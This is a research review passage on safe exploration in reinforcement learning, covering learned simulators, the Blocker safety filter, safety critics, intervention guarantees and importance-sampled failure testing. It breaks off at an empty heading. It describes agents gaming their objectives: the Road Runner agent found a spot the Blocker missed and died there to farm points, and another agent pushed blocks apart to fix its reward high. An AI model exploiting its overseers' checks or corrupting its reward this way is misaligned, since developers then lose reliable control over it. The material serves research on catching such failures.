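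For comparison, the researchers trained reward models on labels from real rollouts in the training environment, using either a random policy or one that maximised predicted reward. Neither reward model recognised any unsafe states, and the resulting agents failed in 75% of deployments. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

The training agent could reach the trap, but a random policy was very unlikely to get there. An agent could move at most 0.01 per step, for at most 1,000 steps per episode. If each step goes in a random direction, the typical distance from the start after 1,000 steps is 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32, whereas the opposite corner is 1.41 away. The policy that pursued predicted reward also rarely reached the trap.

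The result provides little evidence about simulators learned from random behaviour, however, because this task didn't use one. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand and set λ to zero. Each query was a single jump from the starting corner to any position on the map. One early reward model wrongly gave high reward to continuing up and to the right, past the goal. Its high-reward queries therefore landed in the upper right corner, where the user labelled them neutral. A real agent would have needed more than 140 steps to get there.

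Choosing positions uniformly at random across the map also worked, though it took more labels than ReQueST did, so the ability to ask about any position probably mattered more than the four objectives. Reddy and colleagues describe the task as a sanity check in which they expected λ = 0 to do best and λ = ∞ to fail. The agent also met the trap because the researchers had moved its starting point, not because it had become more skilled.

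### Digits and racing cars

The second task was to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better on the test digits than a method that labelled images from the training environment. But Reddy and colleagues had trained the image generator on all ten digits, which they say simplified the experiment. ReQueST could therefore generate digits missing from the training environment, such as a 3, to be labelled.

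When the researchers evaluated the navigation and digit models in the training environment instead, ReQueST did no better than labelling real data, and sometimes did worse. Its advantage on these two tasks depended on a shift between the training and test environments that its queries could cover in advance.

Car Racing is a better test of the learned simulator. Reddy and colleagues trained the simulator using Ha and Schmidhuber's approach, and used the same starting conditions for training and testing. ReQueST's agent earned more reward than agents trained on labels from real rollouts, mainly because those rollouts lacked variety and rarely showed the car off the road. Removing the low-reward queries, which showed the car driving off the road as fast as possible, hurt performance the most.

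Here the strictest setting, λ = ∞, worked best. When the algorithm could choose states freely, it produced trajectories that were hard to interpret, even with a heavy penalty for implausibility, so the researchers also started each query from a real recorded state. This is good evidence that a simulator learned from random driving can supply useful examples of mistakes a random driver might make, but not that it can supply situations only a good driver gets into. Reddy and colleagues say the main practical limitation of their method is that it needs such a simulator, which is hard to learn from off-policy data in complex visual environments. They suggest retraining the simulator on data from the agent as the agent improves.

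### A 3D test with human explorers

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tests ReQueST with real people and a more complex environment. The agent sees a 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of which is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In another, the distance between two red blocks encodes the agent's reward, and touching the blocks counts as unsafe because it would corrupt the reward.

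The simulator learned from 20 contractors rather than from random behaviour. They spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid danger. The researchers told them to go everywhere and do as many different things as possible, including eating some of the apples. Other contractors then watched short clips from the simulator and drew a curve for each one, scoring every moment from very bad to very good. They scored 500 clips of random actions, then 200 clips that the algorithm had optimised for high or low predicted reward. Scoring these 700 clips took only 10 hours.

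In the cliff version, ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena, compared with a standard reinforcement learning agent. Rahtz and colleagues summarise this as an order of magnitude. Contractors' mistakes caused all of ReQueST's falls during training. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. It then ate all three apples, though, while ReQueST's agent ate two. In the version with the blocks, the standard agent mostly learned to push them apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and it hardly performed the task.

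Some of the contractors' recordings used to train the simulator included falls. To check whether this mattered, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with an unsafe state, retrained the simulator and collected new scores. The agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had given the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, so the reward model could learn to penalise falling even from clips that didn't show a fall.

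That approach depends on having states that are nearly unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where there is no intermediate state between a safe grip and a dropped cup. They also note that ordinary exploration wouldn't be enough to learn helicopter aerobatics, because the controls behave differently in unusual manoeuvres. The simulator would need recordings of experts performing them. In the apple task, the simulator had data from contractors who could already open the gate and eat the apples. A developer may not have comparable data for a system more capable than any before it.

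The reward model's error on held-out clips didn't reliably predict how well the agent would do. One reason was that the clips didn't necessarily represent the states the agent reached at deployment. The simulator wasn't accurate enough to predict the agent's performance either, since apples flickered in and out of view and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. So Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be an option in the real world.

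### Random data, expert data and coverage

Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeated data collection for harder environments, but even their success with random data in Car Racing depended on the controller using the simulator for features and learning to drive in the real game. In *Evolutionary Planning in Latent Space* (2020), an agent had the more demanding task of planning its driving by looking ahead in a simulator of the same game. It drove unsteadily when the simulator was trained on 10,000 random rollouts, and significantly better when half of those were replaced with an expert's.

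More recent work supports mixing data, because expert data alone can be worse than data from a learner. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains its policy entirely inside a learned simulator, on 31 tasks. As in Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments, an active agent collected the data and passive agents learned from them. In a simple maze, the places along the active agent's final route had a median of 650 visits in the training data, compared with 55 and 37 for the other two agents' routes, and neither of those agents reached the goal. The simulator predicted poorly in unfamiliar places, and mistakes compounded much as they do in imitation learning.

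Using only the later half of the active agent's data, when it was more skilled, lowered the scores and increased the simulator's errors. Data from an agent that explored for its own sake generally helped, but the passive agents still lagged far behind on two difficult tasks, running on four legs and moving an object. Rewarding the data-collecting agent for both exploration and success could work better. Letting the passive agents add about 10% of their own data often restored performance, and a rule that collected data only when the simulator's errors rose needed less than 6% on average.

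The agents that reached unfamiliar states in Chen and colleagues' experiments were no more capable than the one that had produced the data. They reached those states because they behaved differently, and often worse. So if a simulator fails on a new policy, a developer can't assume that the policy's greater skill is the reason.

A simulator can also learn a policy's habits instead of the environment's rules. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) trained one on an expert's trajectories in Four Rooms, a small grid world. With 150 trajectories, the simulator predicted the expert's usual next move almost regardless of which action the researchers entered, so a new policy tested in it would have appeared to behave just like the expert. With 300,000 trajectories from the same expert, the simulator responded to actions almost perfectly, presumably because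 the expert's less common actions then appeared often enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats coverage as depending on whether the data show the consequences of the relevant actions, which a large and visually varied dataset may not do.

In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) found a small advantage for broader data in simulated robot tasks. They compared the final checkpoint of a training run with an earlier one that had about the same average success rate but could succeed from more starting positions when given many attempts. They used each checkpoint's rollouts to train a network that rates actions, then measured how often it ranked pairs of actions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The network was right 53.4% of the time on one task and 58.9% on another with the earlier checkpoint's data, compared with 52.1% and 54.7% with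 the final checkpoint's data.

*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that random moves in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, were much less useful than a language model agent's own moves for learning how the game works. But the random data also had one fixed sentence in place of the agent's reasoning, so the moves may not explain the whole difference.

### Accuracy where skilled policies go

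*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of whether simulators stay accurate on a skilled policy's trajectories. The researchers tested three kinds of learned simulator on three simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pole and balancing it on a cart. Each simulator predicted up to 30 steps ahead from a recorded sequence of actions, and the researchers compared its predictions with its own encoding of what happened. They did this for random trajectories and for trajectories from the controller that used the simulator.

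In every case but one, the simulator was no more accurate on its controller's own trajectories than on random ones. Missing data probably doesn't explain this, since two of the simulators had learned from their own controllers' experience and half of the third's training data came from a trained expert. Part of any drop in accuracy may come from the measure, R², which compares the size of the errors with the spread of the outcomes. A skilled controller keeps to a narrower range of states, so the same absolute error gives a lower score. Even so, the result doesn't support the hope that a simulator will be especially accurate in the states its controller visits most.

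Good performance doesn't guarantee an accurate simulator either. Some agents that learned from images scored well even though their simulators' predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of one agent that had learned the task directly and made it plan with the simulator alone, its scores dropped sharply on two of the three tasks. They chose simple, predictable tasks, so the findings are counterexamples and may not apply to every simulator.

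Robotics researchers now use video-generating simulators to compare policies before running them on hardware, and the rankings are often very accurate. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real-world evaluations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), whose simulator also learned from failures, reports a correlation of 0.983 for success rates across six policies, with 90 trials each. But these policies already existed, and a close match on six of them doesn't establish that the simulator would evaluate a much stronger policy accurately. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that such agreement may not carry over to a new policy, which might reach states the simulator was never adjusted for or exploit its flaws.

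The size and direction of the errors also vary. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other simulators tended to show failed grasps as successes. The line fitted to their predictions implies that a policy that always fails would appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while a nearly perfect policy would be scored about right. Such a simulator would understate the improvement from a weak policy to a strong one. By contrast, the simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) ranked eight checkpoints accurately but predicted lower success rates than they really achieved.

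The Gemini Robotics Team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour, much as ReQueST does, but with a policy that already existed. It generated scenes containing hazards and ran the policy in them. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop without first removing the scissors lying on it. The real robot did the same things when the team recreated the scenes with props.

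As in ReQueST's navigation task, the dangerous situation didn't have to arise from the policy's own actions, because the researchers could put it into the opening image. That works for hazards that someone thinks to include. But the simulator sometimes made objects appear from nowhere during contact, and its episodes lasted only eight seconds, so it couldn't have revealed a hazard that a robot creates only after several minutes of competent work.

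## A safety filter trained on a beginner's mistakes

A person who watches the real agent can stop a dangerous action without a simulator. But a game-playing agent learns over millions of frames, far more than anyone can watch. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore had a person watch only the first few hours of training, then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate that person's decisions for the rest of it. All of the Blocker's examples came from when the agent was a beginner, but the agent kept learning after the Blocker took over.

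### How the Blocker works

The experiments used three Atari games and had three stages.

1. Human oversight, about 4.5 hours. A new agent plays a slowed-down game. At each step, a person sees the screen and the action the agent proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. A log records each screen and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
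2. Blocker training. With the game paused, an image-recognition network learns to predict the person's decisions from the log.
3. Blocker oversight, 12 to 24 hours. The game runs at full speed, and the Blocker does the person's job for as long as the agent plays.

An Atari agent's death does no real harm, so the researchers treated one outcome in each game as a catastrophe. They chose outcomes that a different action could prevent at the last moment, so the person only had to recognise danger, not play well. Losing a point in Pong wouldn't qualify, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

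The Blocker scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Blocking a harmless action at worst slows learning, but missing a catastrophic one lets the catastrophe happen, and the agent gets no penalty that would teach it to avoid that action. So the researchers suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn the game. However, they could check the threshold only against catastrophes the beginner had attempted, and a threshold that catches all of those may still miss one that looks different.

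| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With the Blocker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 5,000 per million frames | 100 per million frames |

The Blocker has to keep working even after the agent has learned the game, because agents forget. The researchers also trained agents that received the penalty for catastrophic actions but weren't blocked from taking them, and these agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. Once an agent avoids a catastrophe, its new experience contains no examples of it, and further training can make the agent forget to avoid it. A Pong agent guarded by the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe in about 1 episode in 80. When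 the researchers turned off further learning, the rate fell to about 1 in 330, and when they also removed the randomness in the agent's choices, it fell to zero. An improving agent therefore sometimes repeats a beginner's mistakes, which the Blocker's training data cover well. Because the Blocker's own training is over, it can neither forget nor learn anything new.

### Why Pong was easier than Road Runner

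In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents with other network designs, by an agent that used a different learning algorithm, and by one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Whether the paddle is about to enter that zone depends on its position and the proposed move, regardless of how well the agent plays. About 120 examples of catastrophes were enough for the Blocker to learn to recognize these moves.

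The catastrophe-seeking agent was a weaker test of the Blocker than it might seem, because it had learned to enter the zone in a modified game where it didn't have to get past the Blocker. It tested whether the Blocker could withstand many ordinary attempts, but it did not necessarily look for unusual ones that the Blocker might miss.

Road Runner rewards that kind of search. The player flees from a coyote, and an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of Level 1 than by moving on to the harder Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without a Blocker. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the Blocker failed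 because this position looks different from the others.

A low average error rate gives little protection against an agent that benefits from the errors. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous situation in 1,000. An agent that gets into dangerous situations at random will get past the filter once in 1,000 times, but an agent that gains points by dying can return to the missed situation in every episode once it has found it. (An agent can exploit errors in a learned reward model in much the same way.)

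The agent learned to run to that corner because it had millions of frames in which to try things and a reward for repeating whatever worked. Greater skill at the game explains little of this failure, since the catastrophes in all three games are possible from the start and a beginner could have run to the corner too.

Mistakes in the labels also contributed. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting the labels on the 20,000 frames they already had, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 2,000 per million frames to 100. The corrected labels may explain this entire 95% drop, but some of it could be luck, because the next agent may have happened to find different exploits. In preliminary experiments, an agent had fooled an even earlier Blocker with different inputs, so fixing one blind spot evidently doesn't rule out others.

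### The cost of watching for longer

Saunders and colleagues recognised that the inputs to the Blocker shift as the agent learns, and proposed further periods of human oversight to collect new examples. They estimated the cost of such a period with a simple formula:

human time = seconds per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 frames, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. That comes to about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone and attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, and collecting ten would have taken about nine days.

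A beginner agent makes many mistakes, so a person can collect examples of them quickly. A better agent makes fewer mistakes to label in the same time, though they may be ones the Blocker has never seen. If a catastrophe is possible only in a later part of a game, the person also has to wait until the agent gets there. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching all those frames would take at least a year.

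Sometimes a developer can avoid the wait by choosing where the agent starts. In *Space Invaders*, the agent began on the left of the screen, and after the person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of it. It would have taken an estimated 70 hours to collect examples of it shooting the other two. The researchers started some episodes in the centre or on the right instead, and four hours of labelling were enough. In a shorter version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) estimated that watching the whole training run would have taken 125 hours. (At their labelling rate, 5 million frames would actually take 500 hours. The lower figure fits if the person saw only every fourth frame, which is how often the agent acted.)

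New starting positions help with hazards that someone already knows about. In Road Runner, nobody knew that the top right corner was a problem, and the exploit appeared only after 16 million frames. A person who returned then could have collected plenty of examples quickly, because the agent was dying so often, but they would have needed to know when to return. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that if new situations come up late in training, a person must either watch throughout or come back when a detector flags a new situation. That detector must not miss any new kind of catastrophe, so it has much the same problem as the Blocker.

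Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general, an agent either keeps asking a mentor for help indefinitely or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, however, both the rate of asking and the agent's shortfall in avoiding catastrophe can approach zero over time. Pong's forbidden zone is an easy pattern to learn, but the many ways of dying in Road Runner make a harder one.

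### A safety layer fitted to random actions

Random data can be enough if a hazard follows simple physical rules. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), the aim is to keep a measurable quantity, such as a temperature or a distance from a wall, within a limit. A small network learns how the quantity c responds to an action a:

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

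A safety layer then changes each proposed action as little as possible to keep the prediction within the limit. Suppose c is 0.85, the limit is 0.9 and g is 0.1. A proposed action of 1 would bring c to 0.95, so the layer reduces the action to 0.5, which brings c to 0.9.

Dalal and colleagues fitted this model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, then trained an agent to steer a ball or a spaceship in a confined space. With the safety layer, no agent crossed a boundary in ten runs on each of the four tasks. Agents that were only penalized for crossing kept doing it. Updating the model during training did not help.

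The absence of violations is an experimental result. It depends on the model's predictions staying accurate wherever the improved agent goes, and on a last-moment correction near a wall being enough to avoid a crash. Dalal and colleagues left a safety margin so that the spaceship had room to brake, and assumed that the agent would be close to only one limit at a time. They acknowledge that avoiding all violations may not be possible in environments where an action can have harmful effects much later.

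The random data covered these tasks well because the spaces were small and the physics stayed the same. Variety in the data also mattered more than how accurately the model fit it. When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action for a whole episode instead of choosing a new one at each step, the model predicted its own data more accurately, but the safety layer worked less well.

### Safety critics and staged failures

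Looking one step ahead misses some dangers, so a safety critic estimates the chance that an action will lead to a violation at any later point, giving distant violations less weight. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) combines such a critic with two policies. The task policy pursues the reward, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's estimate for the proposed action is too high.

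The critic first learned from failures that the developers staged. For navigation tasks, they placed the agent at various points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a simulated robot had to pick up one block without toppling the others, they steered the gripper towards the target block and added noise to the controls. That produced 20,000 steps of data, 363 of which showed violations. The critic and the recovery policy then kept learning as the agent trained.

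In the block task, leaving out the staged data hurt performance badly, while stopping the later updates hurt it much less. A filter that never changes can therefore work if its first dataset is varied enough, at least in a task like this one. Just 1,000 steps of staged data were enough for good performance.

Thananjeyan and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety. Their method keeps the agent safe if the critic is accurate in the states the task policy reaches and the recovery policy can get out of trouble from there. They recorded which of these conditions failed. In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had flagged the danger, though perhaps too late. When a second robot arm moved through the workspace, that share dropped to 55% with one type of recovery policy and 27% with another. It was zero on a real surgical robot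 that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, so the critic had failed to flag the danger every time. Updating the critic more often with data from the improving agent might help on the real robot, but the block task mainly needed a better way to recover.

### A guarantee for any learner

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proved a guarantee that doesn't depend on which states the learner visits. Their method, SAILR, uses a backup policy, such as braking, that is known to be reasonably safe from the starting state. It estimates the risk of each proposed action, assuming the backup takes over immediately afterwards. If that risk is more than a small margin η above the risk of letting the backup act now, the backup takes over.

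Each step the learner is allowed can then add only a little risk, and the total stays limited:

risk with intervention ≤ estimated risk of the backup from the start + (σ + η)/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, and σ allows for a risk estimate that is slightly too optimistic. With γ = 0.99, a backup risk of 1% and σ + η = 0.0001, the total is at most 2%. The inequality holds for a beginner, an expert or an agent that seeks out danger, so a developer doesn't have to predict where a better agent will go.

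The risk estimate, however, has to meet its condition for every action in every safe state, including states nobody has visited, so a small average error isn't enough. Wagener and colleagues show that if a learned estimate differs from a valid one by at most δ anywhere, σ can grow by (1 + γ)δ. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 could add almost 20 percentage points to the limit on risk. A Blocker that errs in one corner of the screen would break the condition even if it made no errors elsewhere.

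The filter can also limit performance, because the learner can't find the best policy if that policy passes through states the rule blocks. And the agent may still be unsafe without its filter. In one experiment, a simulated running robot trained with a simple intervention rule committed no violations in training but was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the rule. When they trained it with a rule that looked several steps ahead, the robot remained safe without the rule.

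### Violations as the policy improves

Recent work increasingly measures safety throughout training. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of safe exploration as keeping down the total cost of all the policies from the first random one to the last, while still learning to perform well. A training run can do badly by this measure even if its final policy is good. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) reports how far each method exceeded its safety budget on average during training. The P3O algorithm learned faster than both of its rivals on five of eight tasks but had the most violations on seven. On a simulated humanoid task, its average excess was larger than the budget itself.

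One cause of such violations is a safety critic that underestimates costs. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) identify this underestimation as a key factor. Their method stores unsafe states from earlier in training and adds a cost when the agent comes near them again, which significantly reduced violations. This helps an agent that forgets old dangers, but the memory contains only dangers the agent has already met.

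Mani and colleagues address a different source of error. Methods like theirs estimate an update's benefit from the old policy's states, so they must keep each update small. *SHAPO* adds further caution by calculating the update from a nearby, slightly worse version of the policy, which gives rare unsafe actions more weight. This reduced failures during training on several simulated tasks. Small updates limit the error from one policy to the next, but the changes add up over training, and a fixed filter is exposed to their combined effect.

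The strongest recent guarantee relies on a model that recognises unfamiliar situations. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with a cautious policy learned from old data or a simulator. At each step, the method adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost if the agent takes the proposed action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the sum reaches the safety budget, the cautious policy acts instead. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, a forecast of 3 would let the agent continue, while a forecast of 5 would not. The forecast includes a penalty for uncertainty, so it is higher in situations unlike the training data, even if nothing bad has ever happened there.

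Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. They also tested the method on a real robot. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the truth lies within the model's margins of error everywhere. The method can therefore handle states missing from its data if the model is suitably uncertain about them. It would fail if a neural network were confidently wrong about an unfamiliar state, just as the Blocker failed against the Road Runner agent.

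Other methods accept some violations early on or keep a person available. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows unsafe policies during an initial estimation phase and proves that, with high probability, every later policy is safe. The limit on total violations therefore doesn't grow with the length of training, but the early violations have to be tolerable. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a robot system whose intervention agent keeps learning alongside the policy it guards and decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control. A human operator can still take over if it fails.

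## Finding a strong agent's rare failures from its earlier checkpoints

In Road Runner, the agent found a way to die that looked unlike its early mistakes, and the Blocker missed it. If a well-trained agent instead fails mainly in situations where it struggled earlier, a tester can use records of the early failures to decide where to look for the few that remain. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* on agents that fail too rarely for ordinary testing to be practical.

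Ordinary testing runs an agent from randomly chosen starting conditions and counts the failures. One agent in the paper, which controls a simulated humanoid that has to stay on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The chance of seeing no fall in n episodes is therefore (1 − 1/110,000)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a developer would need to run about 330,000 episodes, which is more than the agent's whole training took (fewer than 300,000). A developer who ran only 30,000 would have about a 75% chance of seeing no fall, and might conclude that the agent never falls.

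### Learning from versions that fail more often

The researchers wanted a predictor f(x) that estimates the probability that the agent fails when it starts from condition x. In the humanoid task, x is the starting pose. In a second task, a racing simulator, x is the shape of the track, and a failure is any collision with a wall.

Collecting even 100 examples of falls from the strong agent to learn f would take about 11 million episodes. But weaker versions of the agent had already failed many times during training. For each training episode, the researchers recorded the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. Where the training algorithm added random noise to the agent's actions to make it explore, they also recorded the amount of noise. They left out the earliest part of training, when the agent failed very often, and trained a neural network on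 the remaining records to predict failure.

Uesato and colleagues use a simplified case to explain why this can work. Suppose the probability of failure is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

where g is how dangerous the starting condition is and h is how failure-prone version θ of the agent is. A version that fails 100 times as often as the strong agent then provides examples for learning g 100 times as fast. The network may get h badly wrong for the strong agent, but that multiplies all its predictions by the same factor and leaves the relative danger of the starting conditions unchanged. Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. The method needs only the weaker assumption that the strong agent fails in ways related to the weak ones.

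The gap between the weak and strong agents was also narrower than "checkpoints" may suggest. Some of the humanoid's recorded failures came from adding noise to a policy that was already good. For the search experiments, the researchers tested the version of each humanoid agent that looked most reliable. This wasn't necessarily the last version, so some of the records may have come from later ones.

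### Searching for a failure

To find a failure, the tester draws 1,000 random starting conditions (10,000 in the humanoid task) and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. The tester repeats this with new draws until the agent fails. New draws are safer than repeatedly testing the single condition rated most dangerous, because the predictor is imperfect and the agent might handle that condition well. If the predictor were perfect, repeatedly testing that condition would be best.

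The table shows how many episodes each method needed on average to find one failure. Each cell gives the median of five agents, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | Replaying past failures | Search with the predictor | Saving over random testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | No gain | 5 (3–11) | 198 times (65–250) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times (2,100–3,800) |

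In the humanoid task, the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Replaying past failures means running the agent again from the starting conditions in which it failed during training, most recent first. This is easy, and in the humanoid task it usually took far fewer runs than random testing to find a failure. However, one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle every condition in which it had failed before, so replaying them missed the other conditions in which it still fell. In the driving task, the researchers had trained the agent on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test. Fewer than 20 of its past failures were on tracks that could occur in the test, and it now completed all of them. The predictor can do better because it generalises from past failures to similar conditions that the agent has never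 met.

### Estimating how often the agent fails

Finding a fall in 33 hand-picked episodes doesn't tell a developer how often the agent falls in normal use. To estimate that, Uesato and colleagues still test dangerous conditions more often, but correct for it with importance weights. Let p(x) be how often condition x normally comes up. The tester samples conditions with frequency

q(x) = p(x) · √f(x) / Z

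where Z is the average of √f over normal conditions. If c is 1 for an episode that ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over n episodes is

estimate = (1/n) · Σ c · p(x)/q(x) = (1/n) · Σ c · Z/√f(x)

The weights correct for the uneven sampling, so an inaccurate f makes the estimate noisier but leaves it unbiased (correct on average), as long as f is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

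The square root minimises the variance if f is accurate. The variance depends on q through the sum of p(x)²·f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q is proportional to the square root of the numerator, p(x)·√f(x). A condition that is 100 times as likely to cause a failure therefore gets 10 times as many episodes, relative to how often it normally comes up. To sample from q, the tester draws a condition from p and keeps it with probability √f(x). The tester estimates Z by averaging √f over many draws from p, without running the agent.

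Unlike weights for whole rollouts, these weights also avoid the problem of multiplying over the steps of an episode, because they depend only on the starting condition. The strong agent itself produces everything after that.

In the driving task, the method needed 750 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. In the humanoid task, the method needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000. These savings, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than for the search, because an accurate estimate must account for every common kind of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first failure it finds.

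Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent from one training run. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training. A later version can have a higher average reward and still fail more often, and taking the last one would have been a poor choice.

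### When the strong agent fails somewhere else

Suppose that 1% of starting conditions hold all the risk. The strong agent fails in 1% of the episodes that start there and never fails elsewhere, so its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Weaker versions failed often in the same conditions, so the predictor gives f = 0.25 there. It has seen no failures anywhere else and gives f = 0.00000001. The square roots are 0.5 and 0.0001, so

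Z = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

The tester now spends 98% of the episodes on the dangerous 1% of conditions, and each failure there has a weight of 0.0051/0.5, or about 0.01. In 10,000 episodes, the agent fails about 98 times, and the estimate is close to 1 in 10,000. The predictor overstates the danger 25-fold, but this doesn't bias the estimate.

Suppose the strong agent has mastered those conditions but fails 1% of the time in a different 1% of conditions, where the weaker versions always succeeded. A weak driver might brake early and get round a bend safely, while a better one takes it faster and occasionally hits the wall. The true failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the tester runs only about one episode in 5,100 under the newly dangerous conditions, and a failure there has a weight of 0.0051/0.0001, or about 51.

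| 10,000 episodes | Random testing | Predictor, failures where expected | Predictor, failures elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures seen on average | 1 | 98 | 0.02 |
| Amount each adds to the estimate | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0051 |
| Average estimate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Typical error, relative to the true rate | 100% | 10% | 714% |
| Chance of seeing no failure | 37% | Practically nil | 98% |

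The estimate remains unbiased in the last column, since 0.02 × 0.0051 is 0.0001. But 98% of testers would see no failure and report a rate of zero, and nearly all the others would report a rate 51 times too high. The variance is 51 times that of random testing, and would be larger still if the predictor were more confident.

This example is partly realistic. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that language models' failures on variations of school math problems are concentrated in a small set of inputs. This finding does not establish whether a stronger model's failures stay in the same set.

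Uesato and colleagues knew of this danger and had some protection against it. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk, and the one for the humanoid gave higher predictions for poses unlike any in its data. Neither tendency would help with conditions that the weaker versions had met often and always handled. The researchers also suggest running random tests alongside and using their estimate if they find at least several failures. In the example, 10,000 random episodes would find only about one failure, so the tester would usually keep the misleading estimate of zero.

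The researchers measured the true failure rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, and the estimates agreed with them. The final agents evidently still failed in much the same situations as their earlier checkpoints. A developer who needs the method won't have the resources to run enough random episodes to check this.

### Which conditions are dangerous, and which will occur

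In both tasks, the researchers fixed the distribution of starting conditions in advance and could sample from it as often as they liked. A program generated the tracks at random. The humanoid's starting poses came from a pool of about 60 million that a separately trained agent had passed through, excluding its falls. The researchers tested every version of the agent on the same distribution, regardless of how reliable that version was.

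The checkpoints therefore helped predict which starting conditions would be dangerous, but not which would occur. If a car company's customers started taking a more reliable car onto mountain roads, p(x) would change, but the estimate would still be based on the old roads. The predictor might help identify the dangerous mountain roads, but it wouldn't show how many people will drive on them.

### Forecasting a language model's riskiest query

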